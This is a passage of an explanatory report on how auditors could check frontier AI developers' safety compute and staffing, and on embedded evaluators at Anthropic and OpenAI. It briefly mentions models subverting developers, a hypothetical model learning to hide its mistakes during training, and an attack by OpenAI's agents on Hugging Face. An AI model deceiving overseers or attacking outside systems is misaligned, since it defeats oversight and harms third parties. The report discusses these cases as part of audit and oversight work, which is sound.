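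Suppose the auditor draws 100 projects. The two reviewers agree that 14 are safety research and 72 are not. Of the rest, the first reviewer alone classifies 6 as safety research, and the second alone classifies 8 as safety research.

The two reviewers agree on 86 of the 100 projects, but much of this agreement is easy because most projects obviously aren't safety research. If each had assigned the same number of safety labels at random, they would have agreed on about 67. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.86 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

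Because the auditor sampled projects in proportion to compute, these counts also estimate shares of research compute. The safety share is about 14% if both reviewers must call a project safety, and 28% if either one is enough. The 14% figure has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. The auditor could therefore be confident that the company had met a 5% minimum for safety's share of research compute, but not a 25% minimum. Drawing 400 projects would halve the sampling error, but only a clearer rule or better examples would narrow the gap between 14% and 28%, because that gap comes from the definition.

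The auditor can then compare the reviewers' answers with the company's labels. If the company is honest and the cases are hard to classify, its mistakes should sometimes overstate its safety research and sometimes understate it. If reviewers disagree with 20 labels and 18 of those overstate safety research, the auditor should check whether the company has relabelled capabilities research as safety. The auditor could also use the reviewers' answers to test the AI classifiers that Larsen and Dean want to use on the rest of the log.

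Blinding would be imperfect, since a reviewer who knows the field may recognise a team from its code. The people best able to judge such projects have often worked for a developer or hope to. It would help to use reviewers with different backgrounds, and to include a few projects already known to be safety or capabilities research to see how each reviewer classifies them.

### Relabelling for tax breaks

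Many governments have long given companies tax breaks for research and development, which is hard to define, so companies have a reason to call other costs research.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato et al., 2021) studies a programme that cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for qualifying companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. From 2008 the threshold was 3% for large companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones. A large company with sales of 1 billion yuan and research spending of 25 million would be 5 million below the threshold. If its taxable profit were 60 million, reaching the threshold would save it 6 million a year in tax, and the cheapest way to do so might be to relabel 5 million yuan of office costs as research.

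Using tax records, Chen and colleagues found that an unusual number of companies reported research spending just above their threshold for a tax cut. To check whether the spending was real, they looked at companies' other administrative costs, because Chinese accounting at the time counted research as an administrative expense. Those other costs would fall if a company relabelled some of them as research, but would not need to fall if it really did more research. They found a sharp drop at the threshold. Using a model of how companies respond to the tax cut, they estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research spending.

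The tax cut therefore produced real research as well as false reports. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also found a real increase in research when it compared British companies on either side of a size limit for more generous tax relief. The relief increased patents as well as reported research spending, and relabelling office costs would not have produced patents. An auditor of safety research could similarly check publications, although a company can publish a weak safety paper more easily than it can obtain a good patent.

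The 24.2% figure should not be applied to AI developers, because the gap between their reported and genuine safety research could be larger or smaller. If the figure did apply, a reported safety share of 25% would mean a true share of about 19%. Relabelling may be easier in AI, because a company can honestly argue that instruction training is safety work, whereas office rent is plainly not research. But an auditor with access to code and job logs would see far more than a tax office sees in a company's accounts, which could make the gap smaller.

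The detection method transfers better. If a developer's safety share jumps from 6% to 25% when a minimum takes effect, an auditor can check which category shrank and whether the jobs that moved still run the same code on the same data. She can't look for an unusual cluster of companies just above the threshold, as Chen and colleagues did with thousands of companies, because there are only a few frontier developers. She could instead follow each developer over time, but only with records from before the rule. A regulator should therefore have auditors classify a sample of projects before it announces a minimum, while companies still have little to gain from labeling their work as safety research.

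## How can an auditor check who works on safety and what they can do?

A developer's scheduler records which chips ran which job, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how each employee spent the week. An auditor who asks how many people work on safety will usually get a list of names or a total, which may be accurate but badly misleading.

### Why a headcount misleads

Many AI companies call most of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", so a job title often doesn't show whether someone works on alignment or pretraining. Some people also do safety work only part of the time. An engineer on the reinforcement learning team, for example, may spend every Friday checking whether the model has learned to cheat on its tasks. She should count as about 0.2 of a full-time safety employee, but the company would count her as zero if it counts by team, or as one if it says that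 safety is everybody's job.

The way a company counts contractors can raise or lower its safety headcount. It might leave out an outside firm whose ten specialists test its models for knowledge of bioweapons all year, or include 300 hourly workers who label offensive text. A headcount also doesn't reflect seniority, since a new graduate adds as much to it as a researcher who can persuade an executive to fund a year of experiments. Ilya Sutskever's withdrawal from OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, lowered the team's headcount by only one.

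Organisation charts often include unfilled posts. Before a big release, managers also borrow people who know the model well, including safety researchers, who stay listed on the safety team while they work on the product.

### Counting full-time equivalents

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work of one full-time employee over a stated period. Someone who spends half her working time on safety counts as 0.5 FTE. The measure uses shares of working time, so a researcher who works sixty hours a week on safety still counts as 1 FTE.

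Suppose a developer lists 100 safety staff for April to June. Fifteen of the posts are vacant all quarter, which leaves 85 people. Forty of them spend three-quarters of their time on a product launch, which removes another 30 full-time equivalents (40 × 0.75) and leaves 55 working on safety.

The figure of 55 depends on what the forty people did for the launch. If they spent half of that time testing the new model for dangerous behaviour, an auditor could reasonably add back 15 FTEs and report 70. If they spent all of it fixing bugs in the app, 55 is the right figure.

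The auditor has to count capabilities staff the same way. If the company lists 1,000 capabilities posts but 15% of them are vacant too, only 850 people hold them, and 55 safety FTEs equal 6.5% of capabilities staff rather than 5.5%.

### Evidence about how people spend their time

Measuring safety staff at an AI developer is less developed than verifying compute, and no published protocol for it appears to exist. Larsen and Dean name human labour among the inputs that a slowdown could restrict, but their proposed disclosure covers only compute. None of the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* counts staff either. An auditor would have to estimate safety staffing from records that companies keep for other reasons.

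| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and organisation charts | Who held a post, at what grade and under which manager | People on loan to a launch usually stay under their old manager |
| Project records | Which projects had staff and which ones stalled | Teams may record the work they planned, not the work they did |
| Calendars | How many weeks someone attended launch meetings | Research done alone leaves no entry |
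| Code contributions | Which products or experiments someone worked on | Senior researchers write little code, and an AI agent can submit hundreds of changes from one person's account |
| Compute quotas per team | Whether researchers could run their experiments | A quota may carry such low priority that the jobs rarely start |
| Exit interviews | Why people left and what had blocked their work | Unhappy staff are more likely to leave, and leavers who own shares may say little |
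| Confidential staff interviews | What people really worked on and what they stopped asking for | Memories are poor and some people fear the consequences |

Payroll is a sensible place to start, because a company that falsified it would also be in trouble with the tax authorities. American regulators already use payroll records to check staffing in nursing homes. But checking payroll alone would only reduce the count from 100 listed staff to 85. To get from 85 to 55, the auditor has to compare several records for each person.

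Suppose payroll records list a researcher on the alignment team from January to June. Her calendar shows launch meetings nearly every day from 20 April, and almost all the code she wrote after that date was for the product. Her manager remembers lending her out for "a couple of weeks". Since her calendar and code both indicate a longer period, the auditor would record ten weeks of launch work and ask the researcher whether that was right.

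The auditor could do this for all 85 people. If she picked 30 at random instead, her estimate of 55 FTEs would have a sampling error of about nine either way. That is precise enough to show that the listed figure of 100 is wrong, but not to distinguish 55 from 60. She should also sample people outside the safety team, because 100 engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety would add 20 FTEs. This gives a company that spreads its safety work across many teams a good reason to cooperate.

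The compute log that Larsen and Dean propose would list an owner for every research job, so an auditor could match owners to teams and work out how much compute each researcher had. If the 55 safety FTEs used 1.65 million GPU-hours in the quarter, they averaged 30,000 each, or about 14 GPUs running day and night. If the 850 capabilities staff used 127.5 million, they averaged 150,000 each. This fivefold gap wouldn't prove that the developer neglected safety, since large training runs need more chips than most safety experiments. But the auditor could ask the safety researchers which experiments they had wanted to run and couldn't.

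### Can the safety team get its way?

An auditor has to examine the authority of safety staff separately from their number, because ten people who can obtain chips and delay a release may achieve more than fifty-five who can do neither.

American prosecutors ask about both staffing and authority when they assess a company's compliance programme. Legal 500's *What Prosecutors Look For In A Customs Compliance Program* (2026) describes Justice Department guidance under which they ask whether the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered". For an importer, this includes having a head of compliance with real authority and access to the board.

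*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies similar criteria to AI companies' published documents. It gives Microsoft 0% for having designated people who can challenge management on risky decisions, because the company's framework doesn't mention any. Microsoft gets 25% for its system of reporting risk to senior management and the board, because some test documentation goes to executives under the framework. These scores cover only what is in the documents. Microsoft may have people in this role without having written about them, and another company could describe a powerful safety committee that has never stopped anything.

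*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company's own auditors review who has the right to make decisions, how staff can escalate concerns and who can override controls. Gomez and colleagues expect these reviews to be cheaper than testing models and to stay valid for longer, because governance structures change infrequently. Structures at AI developers may change more often than they assume. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, lasted less than a year.

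An auditor could check whether safety teams can obtain compute by sampling 40 of their requests and 40 of similar size from capabilities teams. For each request, she would record how long the decision took, who made it and what reason they gave. Suppose executives granted 34 of the capabilities requests, typically after four days, but only 18 of the safety requests, typically after nineteen days. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The safety requests may have been weaker, though, so she should also read the reasons for the 22 refusals and check whether executives applied the same reasons to other teams.

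The auditor should also check in the scheduler how much compute each approved request received. A team with approval for 500,000 GPU-hours may receive only 200,000 because other jobs keep taking priority. Requests that researchers never made are harder to detect. Researchers who expect a refusal, as those on the Superalignment team had reason to, may stop asking. The tickets would then show few refusals, as they would at a company that gave the team everything it wanted, and only the researchers could tell the auditor which had happened.

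The auditor can test the power to delay a launch in much the same way. Suppose a developer made twelve releases in a year and safety staff objected in writing to eight. Executives delayed two of the eight, changed one and released the other five as planned. Those five decisions don't prove that the safety team lacks power, because its staff can be wrong. For each of the five, the auditor would check whether the decision-maker received the objection before the company announced a release date, whether the decision-maker answered it, and whether the predicted problem later occurred. If the auditor finds no objections, she should ask staff whether they had concerns they didn't raise.

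Board minutes show whether the head of safety spoke to the directors in person or an executive spoke for her. An auditor can learn more by comparing the safety team's original memo with the version in the board papers. If the team wrote that a test "failed" but the directors read that it "identified areas for further work", the team can reach the board only through someone who softens its message.

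### Interviews in proposals for frontier audits

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sorts an auditor's possible sources into four tiers: structural (organisation charts and board minutes), procedural (request tickets), operational (staff interviews) and technical (system logs). A reviewer who uses only structural sources can learn who is formally responsible for a decision but not how staff behave in practice. The paper also rates the confidentiality of organisation charts as low, staff interviews as medium and system logs as high. An audit of staffing could therefore begin with less sensitive material than an audit of compute.

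In Brundage and colleagues' four-level scheme, auditors make more use of interviews as the assurance level rises. At the lowest level, the auditor receives an organisation chart and a list of key staff, and interviews some of them about reporting lines. In the invented example, she could easily arrive at 100 this way. At the second level she also reads decision records and escalation logs, and interviews people in safety, security, policy and product to compare practice with policy. She would probably need at least this level to arrive at 55. It would take months and might cost $1 million or more, by the paper's very uncertain estimate, and she would still be assuming that the company wasn't actively deceiving her. At the third level she could interview all relevant staff and would have continuing access to internal messages about safety.

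Current practice is more restrictive. Six researchers from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, are to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, although they can suggest candidates. If any other employee contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told the broadcaster that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

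Apollo tests models, so it can check much of what it hears by experiment. In an audit of staffing, the same rule would let the company choose whom the auditor interviews about the company's own conduct. Suppose 28 of the 85 people on the safety team believe that launches have used up their research time. If the auditor picks ten people at random, the chance of missing all 28 is less than 2%, but if the company picks the ten, it can leave out all 28.

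thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another of Apollo's conditions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to attest. This keeps rumours out of the report. But an auditor who asks a company to confirm that it turned down a particular request for chips may reveal who complained about it.

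Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. If the developer in the example won't let the auditor ask the forty borrowed researchers what they did, she could count none of their launch time as safety work and report 55 FTEs instead of 70.

### Protecting the people who talk

Employees may withhold information even when the company allows an interview. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* cites fear of retaliation by managers or colleagues, a belief that speaking up won't change anything, and worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Staff whose pay depends on the company's value also have a financial reason to keep quiet about its problems. The company itself has a legal reason to be cautious, because if a review shows that it knew about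 a danger and did nothing, a court may later treat that as evidence of negligence.

The paper suggests anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protections and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow staff to tell a reviewer. It also suggests bonuses for compliance, which seem risky here. If the whole team earns a bonus when the company passes the audit, a researcher who reports a staff shortage costs her colleagues money.

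People in a small team can be identified even if their names are removed. If six people work on interpretability and the auditor reports that one of them asked for 2 million GPU-hours in March and got nothing, their manager will know who spoke. The auditor could publish findings only for groups of ten or more and keep the details in her own files. Choosing interviewees at random also helps, because an employee who is seen going into an interview hasn't necessarily volunteered a complaint.

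Calendars and messages contain medical appointments, family news and remarks about colleagues. An auditor needs only the hours spent on each kind of work, so the company could blank out the rest or let her read the records on its premises without taking copies. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complaining that none of OpenAI's assessors can see the company's internal Slack messages. Reading them would be valuable the first time, but *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* warns that staff might then move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no trace.

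### What whistleblower channels add

A whistleblower can tell auditors about things they didn't know to ask about, and can do so between audits. In American customs enforcement, where investigators have invoices and shipping records, most fraud cases under the False Claims Act begin with a whistleblower rather than a government audit, according to Legal 500. That law pays successful whistleblowers part of the money the government recovers, so employees of AI developers may be less willing to come forward without a similar reward. Brundage and colleagues include such bounties at their highest assurance level for people who disclose compute that the company hasn't accounted for, but propose none for people who disclose misreported staff.

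An internal channel is only useful if employees trust the people who run it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a row over agreements that appeared to require staff to get permission before contacting regulators. Reports under the policy go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. An auditor could avoid this conflict of interest by giving every employee a way to contact her directly.

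Companies could also publish how many whistleblowing reports they receive and what they did about them. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, calls this "Level 2 transparency". Transformer reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to it. An auditor would need to interpret these numbers alongside her interviews, because a year without reports could mean that staff have no concerns or that they don't trust the channel.

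California's SB 53 expands protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, but it defines "employee" more narrowly than an earlier bill did and sets a higher threshold for the information it protects. A report that a model could help someone build a weapon is much more likely to meet that threshold than a report that half the safety team has spent the spring on a product launch.

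## What can outside evaluators see inside developers today?

By late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outside evaluators examine unreleased models, training records and monitoring logs, and question some employees. None of the engagements they have described explicitly covers compute budgets or safety team staffing. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture may come closest, since Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to check whether it is keeping its safety commitments.

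### How much each assurance level takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time, while an AAL-4 audit is continuous and should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A fixed period | Tests of particular systems, an organisation chart, interviews with some key staff | Much of what the company tells her |
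| AAL-2 | Months | Decision records, escalation logs, interviews across several departments | That the company isn't actively deceiving her |
| AAL-3 | Continuing | Interviews with all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Less, because she can compare what people say with what they wrote at the time |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Checks built to expose deception, bounties for people who disclose unaccounted compute | As little as possible |

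Auditors would start to see resource decisions at AAL-2. Suppose a safety team asks for 500,000 GPU-hours and an executive refuses. At AAL-1, the auditor would know the team exists and whom it reports to. At AAL-2, she could read the refusal and ask both sides about it, and at AAL-3 she could also read the messages in which the team discussed whether to ask again. But if the executive said no chips were free, the auditor might need AAL-4 to be confident that this was true. Auditing a promise such as OpenAI's 20% compute pledge therefore requires AAL-2 if the company is honest, and AAL-4 if it might be hiding a cluster.

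Brundage and colleagues concluded that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lacked features that are standard in older industries. The engagements developers have announced since then give evaluators more access to models than to management decisions.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei called on every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company in his 12 September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, the evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models were aligned. The same day, Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI.

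An evaluator who can check a company's commitments can also check whether it has provided any resources it promised. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge, for example, runs until July 2027, so an evaluator who joined the company in late 2026 with the role Amodei described could have asked whether it was keeping that pledge.

But employee-like access might not have been enough to answer the question. An engineer at a large developer may be able to read most of the code and internal chat but know only her own team's compute quota. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's pace of development, suggested a more precise standard in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes it as saying that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the code and infrastructure access of "an employee studying similar questions". For a resource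 audit, that employee would be whoever prepares the compute budget.

### Anthropic's evaluators

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty will evaluate and red-team models (try to make them misbehave), assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

The post promises that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk directly to staff. It gives a five-year timeframe for investment but no schedule for Faculty's assessments. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the arrangement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other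 evaluators.

The terms for reporting are much less clear. Anthropic says that evaluators can report incidents and inform the public, but that no standards exist for what they should see or how they should report it. A company still working out those details may or may not decide that its evaluators should see a compute budget.

Anthropic was also discussing a pilot of embedded evaluation with METR, which had already seen a good deal of the company's internal evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That part relied on unpublished material, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey on how the company used its models. METR received some of this material through other collaborations. METR said where this evidence had affected its conclusions, but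 did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

METR's review of Anthropic's acceleration, published on 5 November, went further into the company's data. Both reviews looked at how much AI was speeding up research. An auditor of resources could use some of the same records, because a survey of how staff use models could also cover which project they were working on.

### OpenAI's four assessors

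OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and conversations with the researchers responsible.

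Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its six researchers will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. thezvi quotes the first-stage terms, which give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, and behaviour that the monitors flagged. OpenAI will also supply the tools and compute for Apollo's own experiments. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property.

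METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI says in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but have not settled its scope.

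Transluce, which tests AI systems, will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. It will have access to the evaluations and their results, selected models, safety documents and some researchers. The two also plan a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how evaluation results affect decisions to release models.

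Goodfire, which works on interpretability, will use its own software to study the internals of OpenAI's models during training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but also plans to publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since Goodfire's tasks include debugging training runs, which helps the company whatever it reveals about safety.

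### Would any of them see a resource decision?

None of the five scopes mentions compute budgets, staffing levels or promises about resources. An evaluator could still come across such information while looking for something else.

| Evaluator | Evidence about resources within its scope | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Anthropic) | Decisions about how the company builds models; compliance with safety commitments | A stated right to see budgets, and a resource promise to check |
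| Apollo (OpenAI) | What staff did when they found a problem in training | Refusals that never reached the training records |
| METR (OpenAI) | Possibly the size of one training run | The compute for everything else |
| Transluce (OpenAI) | Gaps in alignment testing | The reason for each gap |
| Goodfire (OpenAI) | Possibly the compute used by the runs it monitors | The compute for everything else |

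Apollo's records of interventions are probably the best evidence of how OpenAI allocates safety resources. Apollo Research argues that a third-party assessment of a training run can examine the data, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose researchers noticed halfway through a run that the model was learning to hide its mistakes. They proposed retraining it from an earlier checkpoint, which would have taken 5 million GPU-hours, but a manager told them to add a monitor instead. Apollo might find that decision about safety resources in the records. It would not learn how often managers had rejected safety experiments unrelated to the run.

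METR could learn at most the size of one large run. If that run used 100 million GPU-hours, METR would need OpenAI's total GPU-hours to calculate the run's share, and a separate figure for safety research to compare with that share.

Transluce might find that OpenAI's evaluations cover twelve of the twenty dangerous behaviours that the company considers important. The other eight could be missing because the team lacked chips or people, or because nobody knew how to test for them. Transluce could tell these explanations apart if it could see requests for compute, but its scope covers only the evaluations and their results. Even the follow-on assessment in 2027 concerns release decisions, which are only indirectly about resources.

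If Anthropic interprets its post generously, Faculty could follow an allocation decision from the beginning. An evaluator allowed to watch how executives decide to build a model could also be present when they divide the chips for it. But Faculty's listed tasks all concern models and safeguards, so an executive could reasonably say that the split between pretraining and alignment research is outside its remit.

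All of these teams are also small compared with the records they would have to read. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they described those agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An auditor with a log of every computing job at OpenAI would also have to rely on such agents for much of the analysis.

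### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

The main complaint about OpenAI's first phase, made by thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and promises, though he considers this an evaluator's primary function. The published scopes support this. Even if Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire all finished their work with OpenAI's full cooperation, nobody outside the company would know more about its 20% pledge than before.

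Researchers have also compared the access with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told the American public broadcaster NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem really allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the magazine criticises come from the announcements.

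OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase focused on models during training and internal use, with reports and further embedded engagements to follow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under a voluntary accord it signed at the White House in September. thezvi finds that plausible, but notes that the announcement does not mention Altman's own, stronger pledge.

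Both accounts can be true. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi also cites, considers the four projects reasonable collaborations if they lead to evaluations with better scopes and permissions. The scope of a second phase will show whether OpenAI intends that. An assessor could test a commitment without more access to models by asking one additional question, such as whether OpenAI's safety teams received the compute they were promised.

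### Who decides what the public reads?

Evaluators' access is of limited use to outsiders if the company controls what they publish. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. Amodei had written a few weeks earlier that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

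Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while those evaluators learn how its models work. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, could well be in this group, which would give the company approval over Faculty's reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

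OpenAI's terms have become looser over the past year, judging by three of its engagements:

- In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could make its open model gpt-oss dangerous by retraining it. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to give OpenAI its post for review and approval.
- In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.
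- Under the November terms, Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Transluce accepted a tighter restriction, since it cannot share results about internal-only models with the public.

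Apollo's terms would work for an audit of resources, though the developer could remove the most useful numbers. Suppose an auditor found that a safety team had received 4% of compute after the developer promised 10%. The developer could call both the 4% and the underlying job log confidential, because rivals could learn from them how it runs its business. The auditor could still publish her conclusion that the developer had missed its promise, and say that she had removed the evidence, but readers would not know by how much it had missed.

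Evaluators may also hold back without any instruction from the company. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had removed nothing important to their conclusions about the Hugging Face attack. But they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had shaped their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay makes sense for a security hole, which an attacker could exploit as soon as the report came out. If the finding is that a safety team has 1,000 GPUs when it should have 2,000, the company could use the delay to restore the other 1,000. The team would benefit, but the auditor would need to publish the original figure next to the new one so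 that the report still showed the shortfall.

Developers also want to prevent evaluators from carrying secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. During the summer pilot at OpenAI, an escort accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. An escort does little harm when researchers are testing a monitor, but would be a serious obstacle in an interview about whether managers give the safety team too few chips. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would also make it harder to compare developers, because different evaluators might classify the same research differently.

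### Who pays the evaluators, and for what else?

Anthropic, the company under evaluation, pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the company as saying that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

The two firms also have a larger relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture helps other companies use AI, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation and Anthropic's goodwill.

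On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier developer, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures. Tom's Guide pointed out that the Accenture partnership conflicts with the letter's rule on commercial business. It is hard to see how a joint business group could comply with that rule. Nothing published suggests that Accenture's pay depends on what Faculty finds.

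In an audit of Anthropic's resources, Accenture would have a conflict of interest because its consultants need Anthropic to have enough compute to serve their clients. Accenture would lose business if the audit found that customers should get fewer chips so that safety researchers could have more, but it would have little to lose, at least in the short run, from a finding that Anthropic should move chips from capabilities research to customers.

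METR's *Featured Research* says that the organization accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens to use their models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That answers the concern about funding but not the one about personal connections, which are hard to avoid in such a small field.

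According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to the developer it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if it has already refused once.

Some safeguards against these conflicts exist. Apollo Research does not let anyone with a financial interest in a company evaluate it, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and a process for resolving disputes. These rules deal with individual conflicts and open disagreements, but do much less about an evaluating organisation's need to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and know "that it comes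 at a cost".

Independent funding would help, but someone has to provide it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). A pooled fund could assign evaluators to companies, so that an evaluator would not lose income for writing a critical report on one developer. The developer would still control access to its buildings and systems, and decide who may talk to the evaluators.

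### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In the autumn of 2026, while it was still negotiating with the assessors, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

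Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him or third parties. OpenAI disputed the two researchers' characterisation. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising their contracts.

After OpenAI announced the agreements, the three former employees criticised them as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Balesni said that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

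The researchers have an obvious grievance, and OpenAI has not published its evidence against them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified. A company has to be able to fire people who leak its secrets. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who see three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outside evaluators may tell future evaluators less.

The effect could be worse for an audit of resources than for Apollo's or METR's current work. Apollo can run an experiment on a model even if no one at OpenAI wants to talk, but only the safety researchers can tell an auditor which experiments they stopped asking for.

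## What do laws and agreements oblige developers to show an auditor?

No law in force at the start of December 2026 appears to require a frontier developer to show an outside auditor how it divides its compute or staff. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, because developers who sign it promise to give the people managing their models' risks enough staff and compute. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but mainly to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

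| Instrument and status | Who audits | What the auditor may see | Are compute or staffing in scope? | What follows an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
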